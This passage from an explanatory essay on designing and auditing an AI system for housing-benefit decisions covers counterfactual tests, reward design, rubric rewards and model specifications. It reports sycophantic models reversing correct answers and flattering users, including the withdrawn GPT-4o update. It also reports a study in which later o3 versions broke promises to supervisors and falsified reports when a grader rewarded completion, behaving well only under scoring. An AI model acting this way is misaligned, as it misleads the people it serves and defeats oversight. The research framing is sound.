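|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all statements | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 |
| System B in the illustration | 60 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 45 |
| Gives in to almost any objection | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 5 |
| Applies the rules correctly | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 |

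Medical researchers use the same subtraction to evaluate diagnostic tests. Youden's index is the share of sick people who test positive minus the share of healthy people who do. The office should publish both rates as well as the difference, because a system that changed 45 decisions after a relevant fact and none after an irrelevant one would also score 45, but would fail in a different way from System B.

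If the office tested only relevant facts, the system that gives in to almost any objection would do better than any other except a perfect one. Claimants might love it, but the content of their objections makes almost no difference, since "please think again" works about as well as proof of a repaid loan. People with invalid claims get paid if they complain, while those with valid claims get nothing if they accept the first refusal. This system fails Waldron's requirement that reasons respond to a person's arguments, just as a system that deletes every statement does.

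The test depends on deciding in advance which facts are relevant. That is fairly easy when rules settle who qualifies, and much harder for discretionary payments. The office should also include relevant facts that count against the claimant, because a system that changes its decisions only in the claimant's favour would pass a test that used only helpful facts.

### Prison sentences that change with irrelevant facts

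*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested whether legally irrelevant facts change the sentences that language models choose. The researchers asked models to decide the sentence using 1,100 documents from Chinese criminal cases, then replaced one fact at a time with an alternative that should make no legal difference and asked again. They varied 65 factors with 161 possible values, which produced 177,100 versions of the cases. They left out crimes for which a factor could matter legally, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

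Some of the factors concerned the crime or the people involved in it, such as the defendant's sex. Others concerned the procedure: whether the court broadcast the trial online, whether the defendant had asked for a judge to step aside, how long the trial took, and the judge's age.

The main measure of instability is a weighted average:

inconsistency = Σ(w × p) / Σw

For each factor, p is the share of documents in which changing the factor changed the model's answer, and w is the number of usable documents. If one factor changed the answer in 10 per cent of 1,000 documents and another in 25 per cent of 500, the inconsistency would be (100 + 125) / 1,500, or 15 per cent. This published measure corresponds to the 15 of 100 in the housing illustration, and the actual results were similar. Hu and colleagues report an average above 15 per cent across 15 models, even at the setting that minimises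 randomness. *JustEva* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same data and reports between 13.4 and 14.2 per cent for three widely used models.

The measure counts a change of one month the same as a change of ten years, and it includes random variation. Hu and colleagues therefore also tested whether each factor consistently moved sentences in one direction. In 14 of the 15 models, they found more of these biases than chance could explain. Procedural factors produced slightly more bias than facts about the crime and the people involved, and the level of the court was one of the most influential factors. A model may have learned that higher courts hear more serious cases, and so given a longer sentence for the same crime.

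Most of the models were small or medium-sized, and few reasoned step by step before answering. Newer models may be less biased, although within this group neither larger size nor a later release date predicted less bias. The models whose sentences were closest to those of the real judges tended to be more biased, perhaps because they had learned the judges' biases along with their sentencing habits.

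The study cannot show whether the models would respond to a good argument, because it never added a relevant fact. A model that sentenced every defendant to five years, regardless of what they said, would score zero for inconsistency, the best possible score.

### A legal argument and an appeal to sympathy

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, which earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. They varied a legally relevant feature (whether the lower court's decision followed precedent) and an apparently irrelevant one (how sympathetically the case portrayed the defendant).

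Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the sympathetic portrayal did not. Law students had reacted in much the same way, while the federal judges were influenced by the portrayal and not by precedent. Posner and Saran, who called GPT-4o "a formalist judge", tried several ways of prompting it to behave more like the judges, but none worked.

If sympathy is irrelevant to the decision, GPT-4o passed this counterfactual test and the judges failed it. But Posner and Saran's result can also look like a defect in the model, since people go to a hearing partly to explain circumstances the rules did not foresee. Whether sympathy should count depends on the type of decision. A claimant's sad story should not make an ineligible claim for housing benefit valid, but it may be the best reason to grant a discretionary hardship payment. An office that used the same model for both might decide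 eligibility consistently but fail to consider hardship when awarding hardship payments.

The two studies measured different things, so this result may not contradict the biases that Hu and colleagues found. A prison sentence given in months can show a small shift that would rarely change the result of an appeal, which the court either allows or dismisses. Posner and Saran also tested only one case and one model. The judge's age or a broadcast of the trial might still affect GPT-4o's decisions, even though a sympathetic defendant did not in this case.

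### Models that back down without a reason

Posner and Saran put the appeal to sympathy into the description of the case. A claimant who talks to a system can also object after it has given its answer, and language models have often handled such objections badly. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues gave ten models questions with a fixed set of possible answers, then challenged each answer with a remark that contained no new information, such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46 per cent of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 per cent.

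The models' accuracy fell, which means they abandoned more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. It should have risen if they had been using the challenge to check their work. At the housing office, a model like this might reverse a sound decision because the claimant seemed doubtful.

Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, challenged three later models on mathematics and medical questions with rebuttals that argued for a different answer. The models switched answers in 58 per cent of cases, to a correct answer in about 44 per cent of all cases and to a wrong one in about 15 per cent. The switches to correct answers show why developers should not simply train models to stand firm. Rebuttals that cited sources caused the most switches to wrong answers, even though the researchers had used a language model to make up the citations. A test of System B should therefore include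 statements that only appear well supported, such as a confident reference to a housing regulation that does not exist.

Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, and the rates for current models may be much lower. They also used questions with known answers, which made it possible to distinguish a justified change of answer from giving in to pressure. An office can do the same by testing with claims that its experts have already decided.

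### Testing the office as well as the model

Researchers usually give the model the changed facts directly, but in a real office a claimant's statement first has to reach whatever makes the decision. If the office tested only the model behind System B, it might find that relevant facts changed 60 decisions in 100, even though every real claimant's statement was discarded before the model received it. To detect this, the auditor has to submit test claims through the same form that claimants use. She would then find that relevant facts changed no decisions.

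Submitting test claims this way also shows whether a fact has the same effect however people express it. The auditor could write the explanation of the repaid loan once in fluent official English and once with spelling mistakes and the important part at the end. If the first version changed 75 decisions in 100 and the second only 45, the average of 60 would not show that the same explanation is less likely to help people who write less well.

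Where a person makes the final decision, the test claims must reach that person too, mixed in with ordinary work. Officials may object to secret testing, and the test claims take time that real claimants need. A few dozen cases a year might be a reasonable compromise, though they would give only a rough estimate. If reviewers corrected 30 of 50 planted errors, the true correction rate could plausibly be from about 46 to 74 per cent.

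Test results describe how the office treats statements in general, but a refused claimant wants to know how it treated hers. If the office ran her claim again without her statement and got the same result, she still would not know whether the software had failed to take the statement into account or had done so and her argument was not good enough. The office can give her reasons that address what she said, and she can check them against her statement. If the office has also published its test results, she has some grounds for believing that a better argument would have changed the decision.

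## Whether a reward function can represent how a decision was made

To train System B to give claimants a proper hearing, a developer has to express that aim as a reward, a number that is higher when the system does better. What this number can capture depends on what the developer counts as part of the result.

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished a culmination outcome, which is the final state alone, from a comprehensive outcome, which also includes how that state came about, such as who made the choice. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, gives the example of a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host offered her the most comfortable chair, but would not rush to take it herself. She ends up in the same chair either way, so only the comprehensive outcomes differ. Her preferences look inconsistent only if the process is ignored.

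Systems A and B have the same culmination outcomes, because they grant and refuse the same claims. Their comprehensive outcomes differ on every claim.

### Procedural utility

Economists usually model culmination outcomes, often measured in money. In *Introducing Procedural Utility*, Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2004) proposed adding "procedural utility", the well-being people get from a procedure apart from its results. They accept that procedural utility could be called another outcome, but only if "outcome" covers everything people value.

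Some of their evidence comes from American lawsuits that a court had sent to arbitration. The parties could accept the arbitrator's award or go on to a trial, with up to $800,000 at stake. The parties' own judgments of the arbitration's fairness predicted acceptance much better than the size of the award did. However, some may have called the process fair because they already meant to accept.

Another study used more than 6,000 interviews in Switzerland, where some cantons give citizens more say through referendums than others. People in these cantons were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect was about three times as large for citizens as for foreigners. Foreigners live under the same policies but cannot vote, so Frey and colleagues attribute the difference to the value of taking part. This assumes the policies serve both groups equally well, but voters may have chosen policies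 that suit themselves.

They also expect procedure to matter more to people who cannot easily go elsewhere. In one survey, 82 per cent thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, but only 63 per cent objected to a similar rise when customers had more alternatives. If the same holds for public offices, housing claimants should care more about procedure than job seekers.

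Procedural utility is a kind of well-being, so it depends on what people notice. If an office secretly deletes a claimant's statement, the claimant gets as much procedural utility as if the office had read it. But the deletion is part of the comprehensive outcome, and a reward function meant to capture whether claimants were heard has to account for it.

### Final states and trajectories

Reinforcement learning, the method that trains a system by reward, describes a case as a series of states and actions. A state is the information that describes the situation at one moment. If a case runs from state s₀ to state s_T, its trajectory is

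τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T)

where each a is an action, such as inviting a statement or refusing the claim. A reward on the final state has the form f(s_T), and a reward on the whole trajectory has the form g(s₀, a₀, …, s_T). If the final state contains only the decision and the payment, every possible f gives Systems A and B the same score. A suitable g can tell them apart.

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with 80,000 doses of vaccine for two countries. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to the first country for two months, then the same to the second. The other sends each country 10,000 doses a month for four months. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but under the first plan the second country waits two months to receive any.

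A monthly check detects this. Under the first plan, the gap between the countries is 20,000 doses after one month, 40,000 after two, 20,000 after three and 0 after four. These gaps add up to 80,000, compared with 0 for the second plan. Alamdari and colleagues let the designer choose whether to check at regular intervals or at particular events. A housing office, for example, would check just before each refusal.

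In practice, developers often give a reward at every step and add the rewards up:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The reward is called Markov because each term depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier events. G covers the whole trajectory, but it may not be able to express every preference about process.

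### What a step-by-step reward cannot express

A reward function cannot always represent how a decision was made. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies (rules for choosing actions), a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, it proves that some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the agent's position. The reward for stepping north from a given square cannot depend on whether the agent was already heading north.

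The housing office can run into the same problem. Suppose it wants a hearing before every refusal, but no hearing before a grant, because that would only delay the payment. Take one claim, and let the state contain the form but no record of any hearing. Let h be the reward for holding a hearing, with 0 for skipping it, and let g and r be the rewards for granting and refusing. Ignoring the discount, the totals are:

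| | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | g | h + g |
| Refuse | r | h + r |

The office prefers a grant without a hearing to a grant with one only if g is greater than g + h, so h must be negative. It prefers a refusal with a hearing to a refusal without one only if r + h is greater than r, so h must be positive. No value of h meets both conditions, whatever the values of g and r.

The problem can be solved by adding an entry to the state that records whether the office has heard the claimant. The developer can then subtract 1 for each hearing and 5 for each refusal without one. A grant scores 0 without a hearing and −1 with one, while a refusal scores −5 without a hearing and −1 with one. These scores match both preferences, and the reward is still Markov.

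Abel and colleagues tested how often such tasks arise by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. The share of sets that a reward function could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Adding history to the state always helps in principle, but the number of possible complete histories soon becomes unmanageable. If any of five things can happen at each of 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes a memory of limited size in which older events count for less. That may suit a system that shares out goods month after month, but it suits a hearing badly, because what a claimant said in January should count just as much when the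 office decides in March.

The office would do better with a few well-chosen entries, such as yes-or-no entries for notice, hearing, reasons and appeal, which give only 16 combinations. But someone has to choose the entries, and recording only "heard: yes" treats a two-minute call the same as a careful interview. A reward model that reads the whole conversation avoids this particular loss of detail because the conversation is itself a history.

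The right to appeal is harder to represent because a claimant can have it without using it. If she accepts the refusal, her trajectory contains no appeal, whether or not one was open to her. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call aims of this kind "modal" and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". They proved that an ordinary reward can express a modal aim in any one known environment, but that no single reward can express it in all environments unless the aim does not really depend on the environment. The office could therefore add an entry for "appeal available", but if the council later dismissed its reviewers, the entry would be false until somebody corrected it.

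### Three ways to combine accuracy and process

Even if the state includes the right information, the office has to decide how much weight to give process relative to accuracy. The three systems below are invented. The process score runs from 0 to 100 and covers the quality of hearings, reasons and appeals.

| System | Correct decisions per 100 | Refusals preceded by a hearing | Process score |
|---|---|---|---|
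| C | 96 | 80% | 60 |
| D | 92 | 100% | 75 |
| E | 85 | 100% | 90 |

A weighted sum adds the process score, multiplied by a weight w, to the number of correct decisions. With w = 0.2, System C gets 96 + 0.2 × 60 = 108. A constraint rules out any system that refuses people without a hearing, then ranks the rest by accuracy. Strict priority ranks systems by process score and uses accuracy only to break ties.

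| Rule | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (w = 0.2) | C (108) | D (107) | E (103) |
| Constraint: no refusal without a hearing | D | E | C (fails) |
| Strict priority for process | E | D | C |

Each rule picks a different winner. The weighted sum lets System C make up for its missing hearings with four more correct decisions than System D. The result also depends heavily on the weight. System D comes first if w is between about 0.27 and 0.47, and System E comes first if w is higher. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp argue that the weights in a combined measure should follow from what the concept is for in its particular setting. The office would then have to defend its 0.2 by explaining what hearings are for, and could not try several weights and keep the one that gave a convenient ranking.

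Strict priority has the opposite fault. System E would still win if it decided only 60 claims in 100 correctly, or if its process score were 75.1. Exact ties are so uncommon that accuracy would almost never matter, and when two process scores are close, the result would depend on noise in the ratings. If accuracy had priority instead, System B would beat System A on process score because the two are exactly equally accurate, but real systems seldom are.

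The constraint comes closest to how people usually think of a right. A developer can't fully imitate it with a penalty because, however large the penalty, a small gain in accuracy will outweigh it if violations are rare enough. If the score counted only accuracy, minus 3 points for every 1 per cent of refusals without a hearing, System C would fall to 36 points, well behind System D's 92 and System E's 85. But a System F that decided 99 claims correctly and skipped the hearing in 1 per cent of refusals would come first with 96. Raising the penalty to 30 points would cut System F to 69, but an equally accurate system that skipped the hearing in only one refusal in 1,000 would again score 96.

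Skalse and Abate proved that if a single Markov reward ranks all policies in the same order as some rule for combining several rewards, a weighted sum of those rewards does so too. Therefore, no single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking given by a constraint or a strict priority, except in special cases, such as a constraint that every policy meets. Matching the whole ranking is a stricter requirement than making one particular policy the best, which some reward can do for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. Skalse and Abate use the stricter requirement because training in complex settings rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

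The office can enforce some requirements outside the reward. Skalse and Abate point to training methods designed for constraints and for strict priorities. A simpler safeguard is to block every refusal letter until the file records a hearing. A sensible arrangement would enforce hearings, reasons and a working appeal as constraints, and use a weighted sum only to compare how well the systems that meet these constraints provide them.

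### Can a survey supply the weight?

A developer who does want a weight might look for one in people's choices. In the study of job seekers, an appeal raised the probability of choosing a system by 0.156, and cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent raised it by 0.285, or about 0.01425 per percentage point. Dividing one by the other gives

0.156 / 0.01425 ≈ 10.9

So applicants seem to value an appeal about as much as an 11-percentage-point drop in wrongful rejections. If so, an employer could introduce an appeal, wrongly reject 11 more of every 100 qualified applicants, and leave applicants no worse off by their own judgment.

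The same method gives absurd results when several effects are added together. The effects of an appeal, an opt-out, an explanation and a bias audit add up to 0.481, or about 34 percentage points. By this method, an employer with all four could let wrongful rejections rise from 10 to 44 per cent, although the study never showed anyone a rate above 30 per cent.

Wang and colleagues say that their effects "are not marginal rates of substitution", meaning that they do not show how much of one thing a person would give up for another. Each effect is an average across people, and it mixes how many of them want a feature with how strongly they want it. Suppose half the applicants always choose the system with an appeal, and the other half always choose the one with fewer errors. None of them would trade one feature for the other, yet dividing the two averages would still produce a rate of exchange.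 An average can also be positive when most people would rather not have the feature, if the minority who want it feel strongly enough.

Applicants also chose without knowing how well an appeal would work or how burdensome it would be, so the 11 points measure at best how much they valued the appeal they imagined.

A better survey could ask how low the error rate would have to be before each person gave up the right to appeal. Frey and colleagues accept that people make such trades, since a worker may take lower pay to join a firm whose procedures she values, but they doubt that the rate of exchange is fixed. Procedure matters more after a bad result, so a reward function would need to give it more weight for refusals than for grants. But a fair procedure can also make a bad result harder to bear, because the person can't blame the procedure. A study of British workers found that having a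 say in pay decisions raised satisfaction by about the same amount for high and low earners, so the two effects may sometimes cancel out.

Offering people money for something can also change what they think of it. Frey and colleagues describe a study in which villagers' support for a proposed nuclear waste site nearby fell when they were offered money to accept it. They suggest that residents saw the money as a bribe. In another study, of 900 people, 79 per cent found negotiation an acceptable way to choose a site for an unwelcome facility, but only 20 per cent accepted a procedure based on how much compensation residents would take. A claimant offered £50 to give up her hearing might react in the same way, even if she would not have missed the hearing if nobody had mentioned it.

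A total score also doesn't show who bears the losses. If the office drops one claimant's hearing and spends the money on deciding two other claims correctly, its total score may rise even though she gets nothing in return. Treating the hearing as her right means that other people's gains do not make up for its loss.

Protecting a right involves tradeoffs even when no one assigns the right a weight. A council that funds ten-minute hearings instead of thirty-minute ones has given up some process in exchange for something else. It can reasonably make that choice for everyone at once when it sets the budget. A system that maximizes a weighted sum would make the tradeoff again in each case, and a claimant could lose her hearing because it scored as a poor use of ten minutes.

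### What the reward model cannot see

All three rules depend on the office knowing whether a hearing took place. Suppose that the software behind System B passes only the first 1,000 words of a file to the step that makes the decision. A claimant's form takes up 900 words and the statement after it takes up 300, so that step never receives the last 200 words, which include her evidence that part of her recorded income was a repaid loan. The part of the software that talks to her has the full text, so it restates her account correctly and thanks her. The transcript could be the same if the software had considered the whole statement and found the evidence too weak.

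A reward model does not score the trajectory τ itself. It scores an observation o(τ), which here is the transcript. If two trajectories produce the same observation, they must get the same score:

if o(τ₁) = o(τ₂), then r(o(τ₁)) = r(o(τ₂))

A better model or more ratings would not change this. If auditors correctly labelled thousands of such cases and found that the full statement had reached the decision step in 70 per cent of them, the best a model could do from identical transcripts would be to give every case a 70 per cent chance. That would be a reasonable estimate for the office as a whole, but it would give the same score to a statement that reached the decision step in full and one that the software cut short.

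To separate them, the office would have to give the reward model records from outside the conversation:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The exact text that the decision step received | Whether the statement arrived complete |
| The times of the statement, any draft decision and the final decision | Whether the office had made up its mind before she spoke |
| The files a human reviewer opened, the time spent and any changes made | Whether the reviewer had a real chance to consider her account |
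| The number of reviewers at work and the appeals they have decided | Whether an appeal was really available |
| The versions of the model, the rules and the settings | How to run the same claim again |
| The decision when the office runs the claim without her statement | Whether the statement made a difference |

Most of these are logs that software can keep automatically. The last concerns what would have happened otherwise, which a log of a single run cannot show. Rewarding every changed decision would also favour a system that gives in to any objection. The office could instead reward the system in each case when the full statement arrives, and use separate test claims to measure responsiveness.

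A model can consider a claimant's full statement only if all of it reaches the decision step. The office can check this on every claim using logs, but not from the transcript alone. The check does not prove consideration, since a model can receive a text and give it no weight. The logs should come from the software that assembles the file, because the model being trained on the reward can write "I have considered your statement" even if the statement never reached the decision step.

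## Training models towards respect and what it distorts

A log can show that a claimant's statement reached the decision step, but not whether the letter she received was courteous or addressed it. To train System B to write better letters, a developer needs to score their content, which a language model can do by checking each letter against written criteria.

### From written principles to a reward

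Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced this kind of training in *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022). A model first answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, criticised each answer against a written principle and rewrote it. The researchers trained the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a language model picked the one that fitted a principle better. The researchers trained a reward model using these choices, which replaced human choices about which answer was less harmful. People still chose which answers were more helpful.

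A single choice between two answers combines all the reasons for it, whereas a rubric lists them separately. The method in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has five steps:

1. A strong language model writes a list of criteria for each question, using a reference answer as a guide, and each criterion gets a weight.
2. The model in training writes several answers to the question.
3. A language-model judge checks which criteria each answer meets.
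4. The answer's reward is the weighted share of the criteria that it meets.
5. Training makes answers that score above the average for their batch more likely, and the others less likely.

The reward in the fourth step is

r = Σ(w × c) / Σw

where w is a criterion's weight and c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. With only one criterion, whether the answer matches a known correct one, this becomes the simple right-or-wrong reward that developers use for mathematics.

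Suppose a rubric for refusal letters gives 3 points for a reason specific to the claim, 3 for answering the claimant's statement, 2 for explaining how to appeal and 2 for courteous wording. A letter that does everything except answer the statement gets 7 out of 10, a reward of 0.7. If the batch averages 0.5, training will make letters like this one more likely, despite the omission. Training will discourage them only when the model regularly writes better ones.

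The researchers trained models on medical and scientific questions. In their best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark instead of adding up fixed weights. That model scored over a quarter higher on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, than a model trained on a judge's overall ratings without a rubric. A housing office that copied this method might get better letters, but it would no longer know how much responding to the claimant's statement counted towards the mark.

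Rubrics have since become common in training. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes their use for language tasks without a checkable answer and for systems that also handle images. The Los Angeles police project used a rubric to build its preference pairs.

When a judge's scores are used as the reward, training can multiply the judge's mistakes. The judge that Kumar and colleagues tested was poor at recognising when a reply dismissed someone's emotions. In an evaluation, that error affects only the letters that happen to be dismissive, but training on the same scores would fail to discourage such letters. It would also make any stock phrase that the judge overrated more common.

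### Company rules on how models should treat people

The principles can come from a company's published rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In early 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, these rules included a section on being approachable, which described a warm and empathetic default style. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

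The last two values, human agency and care, come closest to fair treatment. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means that the model should improve people's ability to understand their situation and decide for themselves. Care includes "attending to the circumstances of those affected" and respecting applicable social and professional norms.

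Anthropic's rule is more specific. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Claude to "always maintain basic dignity in interactions with users" by default, and to ignore instructions from operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, to demean users or disrespect them in ways they would not want. Also by default, Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, and must be willing to tell users what it cannot help with.

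A claimant who types her statement into System B is a user, so Anthropic's rule on dignity would protect her if the system ran on Claude. If an official asked Claude to draft the refusal, the official would be the user and the claimant a third party. Askell and colleagues want Claude to give weight to third parties' interests, but the dignity rule mentions only users. OpenAI's definition of care covers her in both cases, because she is affected, but is much vaguer. A system could follow either rule without giving anyone a hearing before a refusal.

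OpenAI also retired most of its detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that the deleted guidance included kindness and an instruction to "love humanity", which he does not consider matters of style. This resembles Darwall's distinction between courtesy and recognition respect. Users can reasonably choose how much kindness they want if it is a tone of voice, but it belongs among the values if it means giving weight to the other person.

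Askell and colleagues generally prefer to cultivate judgement instead of imposing rules, because they think training a model on a narrow behaviour can change it more broadly. Their example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses emotions. A model that followed this rule even when it didn't help the person might generalise to protecting itself from blame instead of meeting people's needs. They present this as their current understanding and don't cite an experiment. A rubric that rewarded a sentence of sympathy in every refusal could have the same effect.

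The companies disclose less about how well their models follow these rules. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it had begun testing models with a set of prompts for each principle and had seen improvement. In October 2026 it acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses its constitution to generate training data and rank responses. Anthropic promises to report departures from the constitution in places such as its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. None of these statements includes a measure of how often a model treats people with care or dignity. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have little independent guidance on writing such rules.

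### Warmer models that make more mistakes

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained five language models on answers rewritten in a warmer style. They instructed the rewriter to add empathy, reassurance, validation of feelings and an informal tone, as if to a trusted friend, while preserving "all factual details". The examples therefore should not have taught the models anything false.

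The warmer models nevertheless had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. They gave more wrong facts and bad medical advice, and endorsed more conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user expressed sadness. Models trained in the same way to sound colder did not show the same drop in reliability, so the extra training alone does not explain the errors.

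A claimant who has just lost her benefit is likely to be upset and may well have misunderstood a rule. If she writes that she is desperate and assumes she has a year to appeal, a warm model may be more likely than the original to leave the mistake uncorrected, and she could miss the deadline. Standard tests of ability might not reveal the problem, because the warm models did about as well on them as the originals.

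Ibrahim and colleagues trained models on example answers, so the loss of accuracy may be larger or smaller when a developer rewards warmth directly. They also studied the warmth of a friend, which a housing office hardly needs. Voigt and colleagues found that respect and formality were separate qualities in police officers' speech. A model trained to be formal and courteous might lose less accuracy than one trained to be warm, and an office could compare the two styles before choosing one.

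### Why agreement earns high ratings

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Researchers first studied it mainly as agreement with false statements, and experiments showed that models often reverse correct answers under pressure. In *ELEPHANT* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues extended the idea to personal advice, where there may be no fact to get wrong. They used the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the image of themselves that people want to present to others. Social sycophancy is protecting someone's face too much, by affirming conduct that deserves criticism or avoiding a correction the person needs.

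Cheng and colleagues compared eight language models with people who had answered the same requests for advice. The models validated the writer's feelings in 76 per cent of replies, compared with 22 per cent for people. They also used indirect language more often (87 per cent against 20 per cent) and more often accepted the writer's framing of the problem (90 per cent against 60 per cent).

Ratings can encourage models to agree with people, because people partly judge a reply by whether it makes them feel understood. A reward based on that feeling reinforces working out what someone means and addressing it, which is hard and may lead to an unwelcome conclusion. It also reinforces agreeing with them, which is easier and requires no understanding of the case.

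In an invented example, ten claimants object to having their claims refused, and two of them are right. An honest model agrees with those two and explains to the other eight why the refusal stands. A flattering model agrees with all ten. Claimants give a score of 5 to a reply that agrees with them and 3 to a clear explanation of why they are wrong.

| | Honest model | Flattering model |
|---|---|---|
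| Average rating | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Correct replies | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average reward with a bonus b for each correct reply | 3.4 + b | 5.0 + 0.2b |

The honest model earns more reward only if 0.8b is greater than 1.6, so the accuracy bonus has to exceed 2 points to outweigh the reward for flattery.

There is evidence that real preferences work this way. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a 2023 Anthropic study in which models of human preferences often scored well-written sycophantic answers above more accurate ones. In later experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated sycophantic replies about their personal conflicts more highly and were more willing to use the model again. The replies also made them more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the conflict.

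Preferences may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues produced it with warm examples, without asking anyone which answer they preferred. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures social sycophancy at every released stage of three training pipelines. The starting level is hard to establish because models that have had only their initial training on text often give unusable answers to requests for advice. If a model learns sycophancy from example answers, a developer who changes only the reward will be correcting it at a later stage of training.

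### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". The company had wanted to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective, but concluded that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

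OpenAI then published a longer account, which Willison (2025) compared to a good engineering report on a system failure. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new model did well in the usual tests before release, and users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead.

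The episode resembles the case of the flattering model in the table, with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in place of the claimants' ratings. It is weaker evidence than an experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once and diagnosed the fault itself. But it shows that ordinary tests and user approval can both miss a problem that some testers had noticed.

OpenAI's first remedy was to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when people eventually discover that the flattering advice was bad. It would help little at the housing office, where a claimant may stay satisfied for years if she never learns that her appeal was hopeless or that the office deleted her statement.

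### Models that increasingly follow the grader

A model can also learn to produce whatever its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores its output, such as a judge with a rubric. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves identically to one that follows the developer's wishes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart.

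The researchers took saved versions of o3, an older OpenAI model, from different stages of one training run and trained two copies of each on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking that promise.

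| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers found a similar pattern when a model could falsify a report. They also tested harmless questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the grader's preference conflicted with someone else's, the later versions increasingly followed the grader. The results changed much less across versions when users' preferences conflicted with the leadership's, or when either conflicted with an invented EU law. So the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

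These versions of o3 had no safety training, and most of the tasks involved coding. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was smaller and less certain. None of the tasks involved hearing a person's case, so the study doesn't show that a model trained to be respectful would behave this way.

Training a model towards respect makes a high process score harder to interpret. System B might invite statements and answer them carefully because doing so earns reward. If it then saw signs in live work that nobody was scoring hearings, or that the grader now preferred speed, it might stop holding careful hearings. Højmark and colleagues warn that good evaluation results can no longer distinguish models that will behave well without oversight from those that won't. Further training may only teach a model what each setting rewards.

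A developer could use the same method on System B. One copy would learn from documents in which the grader rewards thorough hearings and the claimants' council wants quick decisions, and the other from documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy answered 95 per cent of statements and the second only 40 per cent, the thoroughness of the hearings would depend heavily on the grader's preference. Stating that preference in the prompt would be less reliable, because a capable model may recognise this as a test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants. Højmark and colleagues trained these beliefs into the models partly to avoid this problem.

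OpenAI's reorganised rules address part of this problem. According to Mowshowitz, they require the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like an evaluation, unless someone explicitly instructs otherwise. But if a model follows this rule only because a grader rewards it for doing so, the rule offers little protection when no grader is present.

### Scoring respect separately from agreement

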